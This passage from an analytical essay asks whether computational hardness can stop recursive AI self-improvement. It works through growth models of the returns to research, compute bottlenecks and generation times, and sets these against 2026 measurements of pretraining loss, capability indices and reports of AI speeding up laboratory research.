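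Yampolskiy also cites Matt Mahoney's bound on what a program can gain by rewriting itself without outside information. Anyone who has the first version and the number of rewrites can reproduce the latest version by running the process again, so the latest version contains little more information than those two together. A million rewrites add about 20 bits, plus a small overhead.

Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice. But information in this sense differs from ability. A short program containing the rules of chess and a learning method can become an expert player after enough practice against itself. The expert contains almost no new information by Mahoney's measure, because anyone could recreate it by running the short program again, though this would take an enormous amount of computation. The bound therefore doesn't limit how good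 a program can become at tasks that its starting information already determines.

The need for data mainly slows improvement, because experiments take time. It limits how much a system can eventually learn only where the missing facts can never be measured or the system has to work with a fixed set of data.

### Predicting chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. A simple example starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it at each step and discards the whole-number part. In binary, this deletes the first digit after the point and moves the others one place to the left. Someone who knows the first 50 binary digits of the starting number can predict the first digit for 50 steps. After that, no known digits remain, and any further prediction is a guess.

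The calculation itself is easy, so the obstacle is measurement. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every day, and the forecast stays useful until the error reaches a certain size. If the first measurements have an error of one part in R of that size, the forecast lasts log₂ R days:

| Error in the first measurements, as a fraction of the largest useful error | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
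| one thousandth | 10 days |
| one millionth | 20 days |
| one billionth | 30 days |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 100 days |

Forecasting ten days further ahead requires three more decimal digits in every measurement. A more intelligent forecaster could use the measurements better and correct errors in the model, but couldn't recover digits that nobody measured. Approximation doesn't help either, because a nearly correct starting point still leads to a wrong forecast.

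The complexity theorist who criticised Branwen online as lazygraduatestudent suggested that perhaps no AI will ever predict chaotic systems very well, and that the same might be true of how the world will respond to an AI's political moves. Branwen replied that an AI may be able to control what it can't predict.

Control needs far less precision at any one time than prediction does. To forecast the doubling system 100 steps ahead, an observer needs 100 binary digits at the start. To keep the system near a target, a controller can measure it at every step and make a small correction. The controller needs slightly more than one new digit per step and can continue indefinitely. A person can balance a broom in a similar way without being able to predict where it would fall a minute later. Control requires the power to intervene, though, and the theorist pointed out that some hard problems, such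 as solving Go, aren't unstable.

Averages are often predictable too. In the doubling example, the number is below ½ half the time for almost every starting point, so predicting a long-run average doesn't require measuring the starting point precisely. Likewise, two training runs that start a network with slightly different weights may end with very different weights but similar error rates, and developers usually need to predict the error rate rather than the weights.

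Chaos therefore limits how far ahead any system can forecast certain events. AI research rarely depends on such forecasts, so chaos does not limit how fast or how far the self-improvement loop as a whole can go.

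## Turn the difficulty of the problem into a speed of improvement

Estimating the speed of AI research from its difficulty requires knowing how much effort each improvement takes and how much it speeds up later research. Naam's calculation uses only the difficulty.

### Naam's arithmetic

Naam gave two versions of the calculation. In the original, which *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, difficulty grows as the square of intelligence, and an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. This follows if a system of level I supplies I units of design effort and designing a system of level I takes I² units. A system of level 2 then supplies 2 units, enough to design a system of level √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70% of its own level.

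By that rule, a human team at level 1 could only have designed a system of level 1, so the rule can't explain where the level-2 system came from. Branwen's simpler objection is that the AI could easily copy itself, which would give it a successor 100% as intelligent.

In Naam's updated version, the new AI is 40% more intelligent than the old one, the next is 19% more intelligent than that, and the gains level off at an overall doubling. The numbers fit a rule under which an AI that is x times as intelligent as its designer can design one √x times as intelligent as itself. Starting from x = 2, the gains multiply to

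2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) × ... = 2.

This rule is hard to justify because it makes an AI's design ability depend on who designed it. Two equally intelligent AIs would produce different successors if one had cleverer builders.

Branwen also objects that Naam holds the amount of computing fixed, although an AI that obtains more can keep improving.

### A model of effort and output

A better model keeps track of time and lets research accumulate. Suppose that reaching level I takes a total research effort of I^p, counted from the beginning of the field, and that a system of level I does research at a rate of I^a. The total effort then grows at the rate

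d(I^p)/dt = I^a.

Going from level I to level 2I takes effort proportional to I^p, and the systems doing the work supply that effort at a rate proportional to I^a. The time is therefore proportional to I^(p−a), so each doubling takes 2^(p−a) times as long as the one before. If a is greater than p, the doublings get shorter by a constant factor, and infinitely many fit into a finite time. If a equals p, every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. If a is smaller than p, each doubling takes longer than the last.

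Starting from level 1, the exact solution is

I^(p−a) = 1 + (p − a)t/p,

or I = e^(t/p) when a equals p. If a is smaller than p, the level eventually grows as t^(1/(p−a)). The table uses Naam's p = 2 and measures time in years, assuming that a level-1 system would take one year to repeat all the research done so far:

| Output grows as | Level after t years | Level 2 | Level 8 | Level 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
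| I³ | 1/(1 − t/2) | 1 year | 1.75 years | 1.998 years |
| I² | e^(t/2) | 1.4 years | 4.2 years | 13.8 years |
| I | 1 + t/2 | 2 years | 14 years | 1,998 years |

The last row uses the assumptions of Naam's original version, with difficulty I² and output I. The level rises by half a unit every year. This is slow in percentage terms, but the level doesn't stop at a doubling or converge at all, because a system can keep working on its successor for as long as the job takes.

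In the first row, the level becomes infinite after two years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. But such a model can still fit a real process well over a large range, just as an exponential curve often fits the start of a process that later levels off.

Naam also considered exponentially growing difficulty. Suppose reaching level I takes a total of 2^I units of effort, and a system at level I does I units a year. Going from level 10 to 11 takes another 1,024 units, which is almost a century of work at about 10 or 11 units a year. Going from 20 to 21 takes about 51,000 years. The level then grows roughly as the logarithm of time.

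### The choice of scale

These labels all depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. If we use the scale J = I², Naam's quadratic difficulty becomes linear, since level J takes J units of effort. Naam wrote that there is no takeoff unless difficulty is linear or very close to it, but changing the scale doesn't change the systems or the time needed to build them. The formula for output also changes, from I to √J.

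Changing the scale from I to J = I^k divides both p and a by k, so the ratio r = a/p stays the same. The ratio also stays the same on a logarithmic scale, L = log₂ I, where effort becomes 2^(pL) and output becomes 2^(aL). Difficulty and output are now both exponential in L, and the time to reach any given system hasn't changed. Exponential difficulty leads to logarithmic growth only if output rises much more slowly than difficulty.

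The ratio r measures how the rate of research depends on total effort, without reference to intelligence. If E is the total effort so far, then E = I^p and the rate of research is I^a = E^r, so a 1% rise in total effort raises the rate of research by about r%. Economists call this the returns to research. If r is 1.5, doubling the total effort makes research 2.8 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 71% as long. If r is 0.5, research becomes 1.4 times as fast and the next doubling takes 41% longer.

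Ord reaches a similar result for a wider class of models. Replacing a measure with its logarithm can change whether growth counts as faster than exponential, but not whether it becomes infinite in finite time.

### Why a complexity class does not determine r

Complexity theory describes how the number of steps grows with the size of an instance. Calculating r also requires knowing how much solving a larger instance speeds up research.

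Suppose designing each new system means solving an instance with one more variable by brute force, which takes 2ⁿ steps for n variables. If each extra variable raises research output by 10%, output is 1.1ⁿ and r is log₂ 1.1, or about 0.14. If it doubles output, r is 1. If it triples output, r is about 1.58 and output in the model becomes infinite in finite time, although the problem and the algorithm are the same in all three cases.

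A better algorithm also raises r. Cutting the running time from 2ⁿ to 1.307ⁿ, the best known worst-case bound for 3-SAT, multiplies r by about 2.6, so r in the 10% case would rise to 0.36.

It is hard to think of a task in which one more variable would double the speed of research, so a self-improvement loop that depended on brute force would probably slow down. The sceptics' intuition is sound in this case, but it rests on a judgement about the value of solving larger instances, which no hardness theorem provides.

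### Estimates of r

Yudkowsky made "returns on cognitive reinvestment" the centre of the debate in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He noted that earlier writers had proposed formulas for sharp economic or technological speedups but had made very little attempt to formalise Good's argument.

Recent models mostly adapt a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of work that AI systems can do with a given amount of computing, and L for the amount of research labour. Ord gives the central equation as

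dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is positive if new ideas get harder to find as A rises. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L is proportional to A. Rearranging the equation shows that A^β grows at a rate proportional to A^λ, so p is β, a is λ and r is λ/β.

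For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 give r = 1.2. Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is 1.1 here. Both quantities exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. Ord adds that, strictly speaking, this is a model of an efficiency explosion and something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also research ways to make themselves more intelligent.

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast inputs and results have grown. If research effort doubles every two years while software efficiency doubles every year, r is about 2. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduced new methods for estimating r, along with new estimates. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, the plausible values of r range from below 1 to above 1.

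In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden adjusted such figures for limited computing and for AI becoming smarter over time, and put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They thought it about 60% likely that progress would accelerate, at least initially, once AI had automated AI research. They also estimated that this automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.

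If software efficiency had previously doubled every eight months, the median speedup would cut the first doubling to one month. The table shows what follows for several values of r, assuming that twice the efficiency means twice the research and that r stays constant:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First 5 doublings | First 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | 98 months | about 1,490 years |
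| 0.9 | 1.08 times | 5.9 months | 14.5 months |
| 1 | the same | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 4.0 months | 6.3 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 2.3 months | 2.5 months |

Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times as efficient. This takes about fifteen centuries at the bottom of Forethought's range for r, and less than three months at the top. Near the middle, whether r is above or below 1 matters less than the debate about it suggests. With r = 0.9, progress slows down from the first month, but the thousandfold gain takes only a little more than a year. Forecasting therefore requires the length of the first doubling as well as r.

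### Limited computing for experiments

The main dispute about these estimates concerns computing power. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a million of them sharing enough chips for a thousand may spend most of their time waiting. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats cognitive labour and computing power as two inputs to research. If they are what economists call gross complements, so that plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of the other, a loop that increases only the labour will stall.

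The strength of the effect depends on the formula that combines the inputs. A common choice is the Cobb–Douglas formula, in which research output might be K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where K is the computing available for research and L is labour. With K fixed, a thousand times as much labour gives ten times as much research, and r falls to a third of its unadjusted value. The loop can then accelerate only if the unadjusted value was above 3.

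With complements, the limit is much stricter. Suppose output is 2/(1/K + 1/L), and both inputs start at 1. If K stays fixed, ten times as much labour raises output from 1 to 1.82, and unlimited labour can't raise it above 2. As labour grows, the effective r falls towards zero, whatever its original value.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, uses the Cobb–Douglas formula with a weight of about two-thirds on computing. It estimates growth rates in a leading laboratory of about 1.3 for computing, 0.85 for labour and 1.1 for software. When both inputs grow, their weighted growth is about 1.15, so r is about 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. If only labour grows, r drops to about 0.32, well below the threshold.

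One reply to this calculation is that better software lets the same chips run more experiments, because each experiment needs less computing. If software efficiency doubles and a laboratory can run twice as many useful experiments on its existing chips, the effective K doubles along with L, and the threefold reduction disappears. This reply works for experiments on models of a fixed ability, but less well if researchers have to test their ideas on the largest models, which tend to use all the computing the laboratory can spare.

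Forethought's median of 1.2 already includes a deduction for limited computing, so the two sides disagree about the size of the deduction. Historical data can't easily settle this, because laboratories have increased their staff and computing together. The forum post proposes randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and measuring their progress. It also suggests testing how much of the apparent software progress comes from better data.

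### Thorstad's argument from diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that improvement could accelerate for long. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

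These examples show that ideas get harder to find, but a new drug or a better variety of wheat doesn't do research. In the model, *a* is close to zero for both, so the examples are weak evidence about a loop that produces researchers.

Thorstad's example of computer chips is closer to AI. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014. Keeping up that pace required about 18 times as much research effort by the end of the period, so the productivity of semiconductor research fell by the same factor.

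A large fall in research productivity is compatible with accelerating growth. In this example, the number of transistors doubled about 21.5 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, which is only about 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistors. If chips had done the research themselves, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, r would have been about 5. It would have stayed above 1, and growth would have accelerated, as long as each doubling of transistors raised research output by more than about 14%.

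Thorstad's strongest evidence concerns that last condition. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing had produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so their linear gains partly reflect the scale. But the other examples suggest that doubling a system's computing can improve its results by much less than a factor of two. If research behaves similarly, a is small and r could be below 1 even for software that improves quickly.

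Thorstad also argues that acceleration has to last through many rounds to leave human ability far behind, and that a few early successes can't show that it will. David Chalmers supported his case for an intelligence explosion with the example of Alan Turing, whose advantage over an average person led to the computer. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when few of the easy discoveries had been made. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of accelerating growth to the human population and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. The United Nations' 2019 projection instead has the population levelling off at about 11 billion around 2100.

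This is a good reason to distrust any forecast that holds r constant over a thousandfold improvement. It doesn't show that r is below 1 now, or when it would fall below 1.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

In the equations so far, every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to train, test and deploy a new model before it can help design the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. His examples range from seconds for an AI that rewrites the software around itself, to months for a better way to train models, to decades for a new way of manufacturing chips.

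A fixed generation time prevents A from becoming infinite in a finite time, however large the gains are. If A starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of A² a year, it becomes infinite after one year. If A instead increases by A² at the end of each year, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806. This is faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite after any number of years.

Ord proves that growth becomes infinite in finite time only if two conditions hold. The rounds must shorten fast enough for their total time to be finite, and the total of the gains must have no limit. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is the series that Yampolskiy used, which grows without limit, so this can't happen even if the gains are astronomical. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and gains of only 1/n per round are enough for it to happen.

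One of Ord's examples comes from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the third takes six months. The speed grows without limit as the total time approaches four years.

If each generation takes some minimum time, speed eventually grows exponentially instead of becoming infinite after four years. Suppose no doubling can take less than a month, because making and installing new hardware takes that long. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months as before, and every later one takes a month. After four years the computers are 64 times as fast as at the start, and a year later they are about 262,000 times as fast.

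Ord considers it quite plausible that growth would first accelerate as AI systems replaced people and the generation time fell, then settle into a fast exponential, and finally level off as it approached some limit. Infinite growth is harder to reach than the earlier models imply, because they require only r > 1, while Ord also requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.

Ord also warns that measurements during the process can't show how it will end. If monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the level would be finite at every later date, even though those rates look like the start of growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. He suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

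A hard problem could slow the loop by setting a minimum time for each round, for example if every round needed a month of calculations that can't run in parallel. The speed of improvement would still depend on the gain per round. With a one-month minimum, a gain of 10% per round allows at most about a threefold improvement a year, while a doubling per round allows up to 4,096-fold. Even a steady speedup could be very disruptive. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and then stopped accelerating it, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

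## Compare the prediction with measured progress

If a complexity barrier were already holding back AI research, each gain of the same size would take more effort than the last, and neither better researchers nor more computing power would restore the old pace. Most measurements from 2026 show progress speeding up instead, though some don't, and causes unrelated to complexity can also slow progress or make it seem slower.

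### What a barrier would look like in data

Suppose each improvement meant solving an instance with one more variable by brute force, which takes 2ⁿ steps. If laboratories quadrupled their computing every year, they could add two variables a year. A chart of progress over time would show a straight line, although each improvement took twice as many steps as the one before. The barrier would show only on a chart of progress against computing used, or when computing stopped growing. Likewise, faster progress over time may only mean that laboratories are spending more.

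A rising cost per gain has several possible causes, with different remedies:

| Cause | What would restore the pace |
|---|---|
| A complexity barrier | replacing the hard task with an easier one |
| Researchers have used up the easy ideas | a new approach |
| Too few chips for experiments | more chips |
| Too little data | new measurements or examples |
| The test has a maximum score | a harder test |
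| Researchers have moved to other work | moving them back |

The NanoGPT speedrun shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed error as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to just under three minutes in January 2025, but only by about another quarter over the next ten months. Either a barrier or a shortage of easy ideas would produce this slowdown. A study in METR's *Notes*, a page of short studies from an organisation that evaluates AI models, separates human contributions to the contest from those of AI agents. If a barrier caused the slowdown, the arrival of capable agents shouldn't speed up progress again.

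### The long-run record of algorithms

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson surveyed 113 families of algorithms, each containing the methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. They used textbooks and research papers to trace how the best worst-case running time in each family had changed since the 1940s. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that they changed what people could use computers for. For inputs of a million items, 30% of the families had improved at least as fast as computer hardware. This rose to 43% for a billion items, because an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly saves more time on larger inputs.

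Some families stopped improving because their first good algorithm was already close to the best possible. Sorting by comparing pairs of items needs about n log n comparisons, and merge sort, which dates from 1945, uses about that many. Others were stuck for decades and then improved. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a polynomial-time method for scheduling equal-length jobs on three identical machines when some jobs can't start until others have finished. This problem had been open since the 1970s.

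The survey covers exact methods and their worst cases, so it leaves out near-optimal answers, typical instances and constant factors, where AI developers make many of their gains. It also counts some methods that are too slow to use on problems of realistic size. It therefore doesn't show that half of AI research is stuck, or that algorithms generally improve as fast as chips.

### How much of the gain depends on scale

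In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had reduced the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the requirement halved roughly every nine months.

In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of this gain. They removed the main innovations from small models and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. With other innovations from the literature included, the total was still below 100-fold.

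Most of the missing gain depended on scale. The advantage of transformers over the LSTM, the older design they replaced, grows with the amount of computing used in training, from modest for small models to very large for big ones. After allowing for this, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of 6,930-fold, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

Estimates of r depend on how fast efficiency has grown. A hundredfold gain in eleven years means the computing requirement halved only every 20 months. If algorithms improve that slowly when computing is fixed, an estimate of r based on the 22,000-fold figure is more than twice as high as it should be.

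Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that the correction lowers r, but argues that the reduction is small for the figures companies probably use. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, the 2026 methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But in a loop with fixed computing, the company could use only 10²⁵ operations to train a model with the 2026 methods. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that model, the 2026 methods are 2.5 times as efficient at that scale.

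Even this small correction matters when r is close to 1. It lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, which would reduce an r of 1.2 to about 0.9. Estimates based on a decade of public results may need a larger correction than those based on a company's yearly comparisons. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

### Pretraining loss since 2022

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict a large body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that most other techniques harness intelligence that comes from this stage. His post, dated 22 November, includes OpenAI's internal record of pretraining loss, which the company measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training.

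Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave the token that came next. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

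In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, which cover 13 models. Two straight lines fit the data well, with a bend in February 2026. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

The usual scaling laws predict a slowdown. Loss approaches a floor, and each tenfold increase in computing removes the same fraction of the remaining gap. If that fraction is 10% and the loss starts 0.5 above the floor, the first tenfold increase removes 0.05 and the second only 0.045.

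The years before the bend look much more like evidence of a barrier. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A sceptic in late 2025 could have concluded that pretraining had reached its limit, shortly before it began to improve again.

The faster fall doesn't prove that AI is speeding up research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and that when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power at once.

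A rough calculation makes this plausible. If loss falls in proportion to the logarithm of computing, that logarithm would have to grow 7.1 times as fast for computing alone to explain a fall 7.1 times as fast. If computing for pretraining had previously quadrupled every year, it would now have to grow about 19,000-fold a year. But if it had grown by only 30% a year, a little over sixfold would be enough. Even on gw's account, more computing and accumulated ideas ended the flat years, so a complexity barrier didn't cause them.

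There are also doubts about the measurements. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Newer OpenAI models divide text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and the company may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress around 2024. This wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokens again.

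### Capability scores

Pretraining loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards models for succeeding at tasks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point while publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI, whose models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

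Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this effect for reasoning models that anyone can download. He measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores across all downloadable reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Pretraining loss can therefore stay flat while capabilities improve at about half the overall rate, at least for these models.

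On the same index, Epoch AI scores GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6 in March 2026. Most of this rise came before OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly.

Epoch AI also tested four measures of capability for acceleration and found it in three. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. Scores on the fourth measure, from WeirdML V2, rose at a steady rate. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions, so the lack of acceleration may reflect what developers chose to train models for.

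Even a real acceleration may happen only once. The blogger nostalgebraist compared individual laboratories' scores in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still active in 2026. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and then stayed steady, and Anthropic's did much the same in late 2025. Both jumps could have come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic may have adopted later than OpenAI. If so, neither jump would be evidence that AI systems were speeding up their own development.

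Future slowdowns may be harder to interpret. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skills relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If the best models approach a test's maximum score, their results will level off even if their abilities keep improving.

### The speed of research inside laboratories

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used confidential evidence from inside the company to examine whether AI speeds up AI research, though Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to the summary in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), progress at Anthropic had become roughly twice as fast, while the growth of its training compute had not sped up. METR guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up.

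By contrast, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, although AI was automating some components. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed the new model's score, which was above the company's trend, to more computing and investment.

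A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The term here included AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug later systems.

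The two statements are compatible. Suppose equal gains require twice as much research effort every year, but Google's staff and computing supply only 1.5 times as much. If AI raises their output by a third each year, progress continues at the same speed, even though AI is a major factor in the gains.

Forecasters have taken the evidence of faster research seriously. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward sharply in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026. All the forecasters in the update now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a large deliberate slowdown. Previously, the forecaster with the earliest forecast put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. The forecasters now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between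 35% and 65%.

The forecast is based mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so it is an interpretation of such measurements and not independent confirmation of them. Davidson finds the same kind of evidence less conclusive. He thinks it makes accelerating progress more likely, but says the outcome "could still go either way".

### AI's record on open problems

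Open problems in mathematics give another test. OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 722 manuscripts that settled 372 major open problems, according to Fortnow. The model solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have been given more than 3,700, if both figures count problems in the same way. None of the results brought anyone closer to settling whether P equals NP.

The failures don't show that AI can't solve the other problems. Some may have needed more time or an idea that the model missed, and some of the statements may be impossible to prove or disprove from the usual axioms. The list was also unusually difficult, since it contained only problems that people had failed to solve.

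Repeated attempts would be more informative than the overall success rate. If each independent attempt had a 10% chance of solving any given problem, ten attempts would solve about 65% of them. If the model could solve only the 10% of problems it had already solved, nine more attempts would solve no others. Both cases give the same 10% success rate on the first attempt.

A third possibility fits the sceptic's prediction better. Each tenfold increase in computing might let the model solve another tenth of the list, or about 370 more problems. Testing this would require success rates at several levels of computing.

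Later events show that AI's failure to solve a problem by a given date is weak evidence that the problem is hard. OpenAI announced its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis less than three weeks after the October release. In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. He admitted on the blog Computational Complexity in November 2026 that he hadn't imagined AI finding the proofs itself in less than five years. He still believes that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

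### Which values of r remain possible

If a barrier had already stopped the loop as a whole, r would be close to zero, and the measurements rule this out. If r were 0.05 and research inputs tripled every year, efficiency would grow by less than 6% a year and would not double in eleven years. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain over a similar period, during which computing also grew.

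The speedup at Anthropic, if AI caused it, also counts against the strictest view of how much a shortage of computing limits progress. Extra labour alone can never quite double output under the earlier formula for complements, with both inputs starting equal, whereas eight times as much labour would double it under the Cobb–Douglas formula with a one-third weight on labour.

Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa infers from this in METR's *Notes* that individual researchers have probably become more than twice as productive. If their total research labour rose less than eightfold, either labour counts for more than a third or something other than AI helped. Davidson notes that the evidence also fits a milder shortage of computing, which would limit research speed to several times today's pace.

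For a loop with fixed computing power, r could still be below or above 1. It could be near 0.3 if most past gains depended on having more chips, or above 1 if better algorithms help almost as much without larger training runs. Even an r as high as 3.6 would not have produced runaway growth so far, because people still do much of the research.

The data are also consistent with barriers on particular tasks and with a barrier at some higher level of capability. If the computing needed for progress rose exponentially, exponentially growing spending could hide it, as in the brute-force example. A clearer test would be to hold laboratories' computing constant while AI systems did nearly all the research. Growth would then speed up if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1, though a slowdown might come from a shortage of data or experiments rather than from computational hardness.
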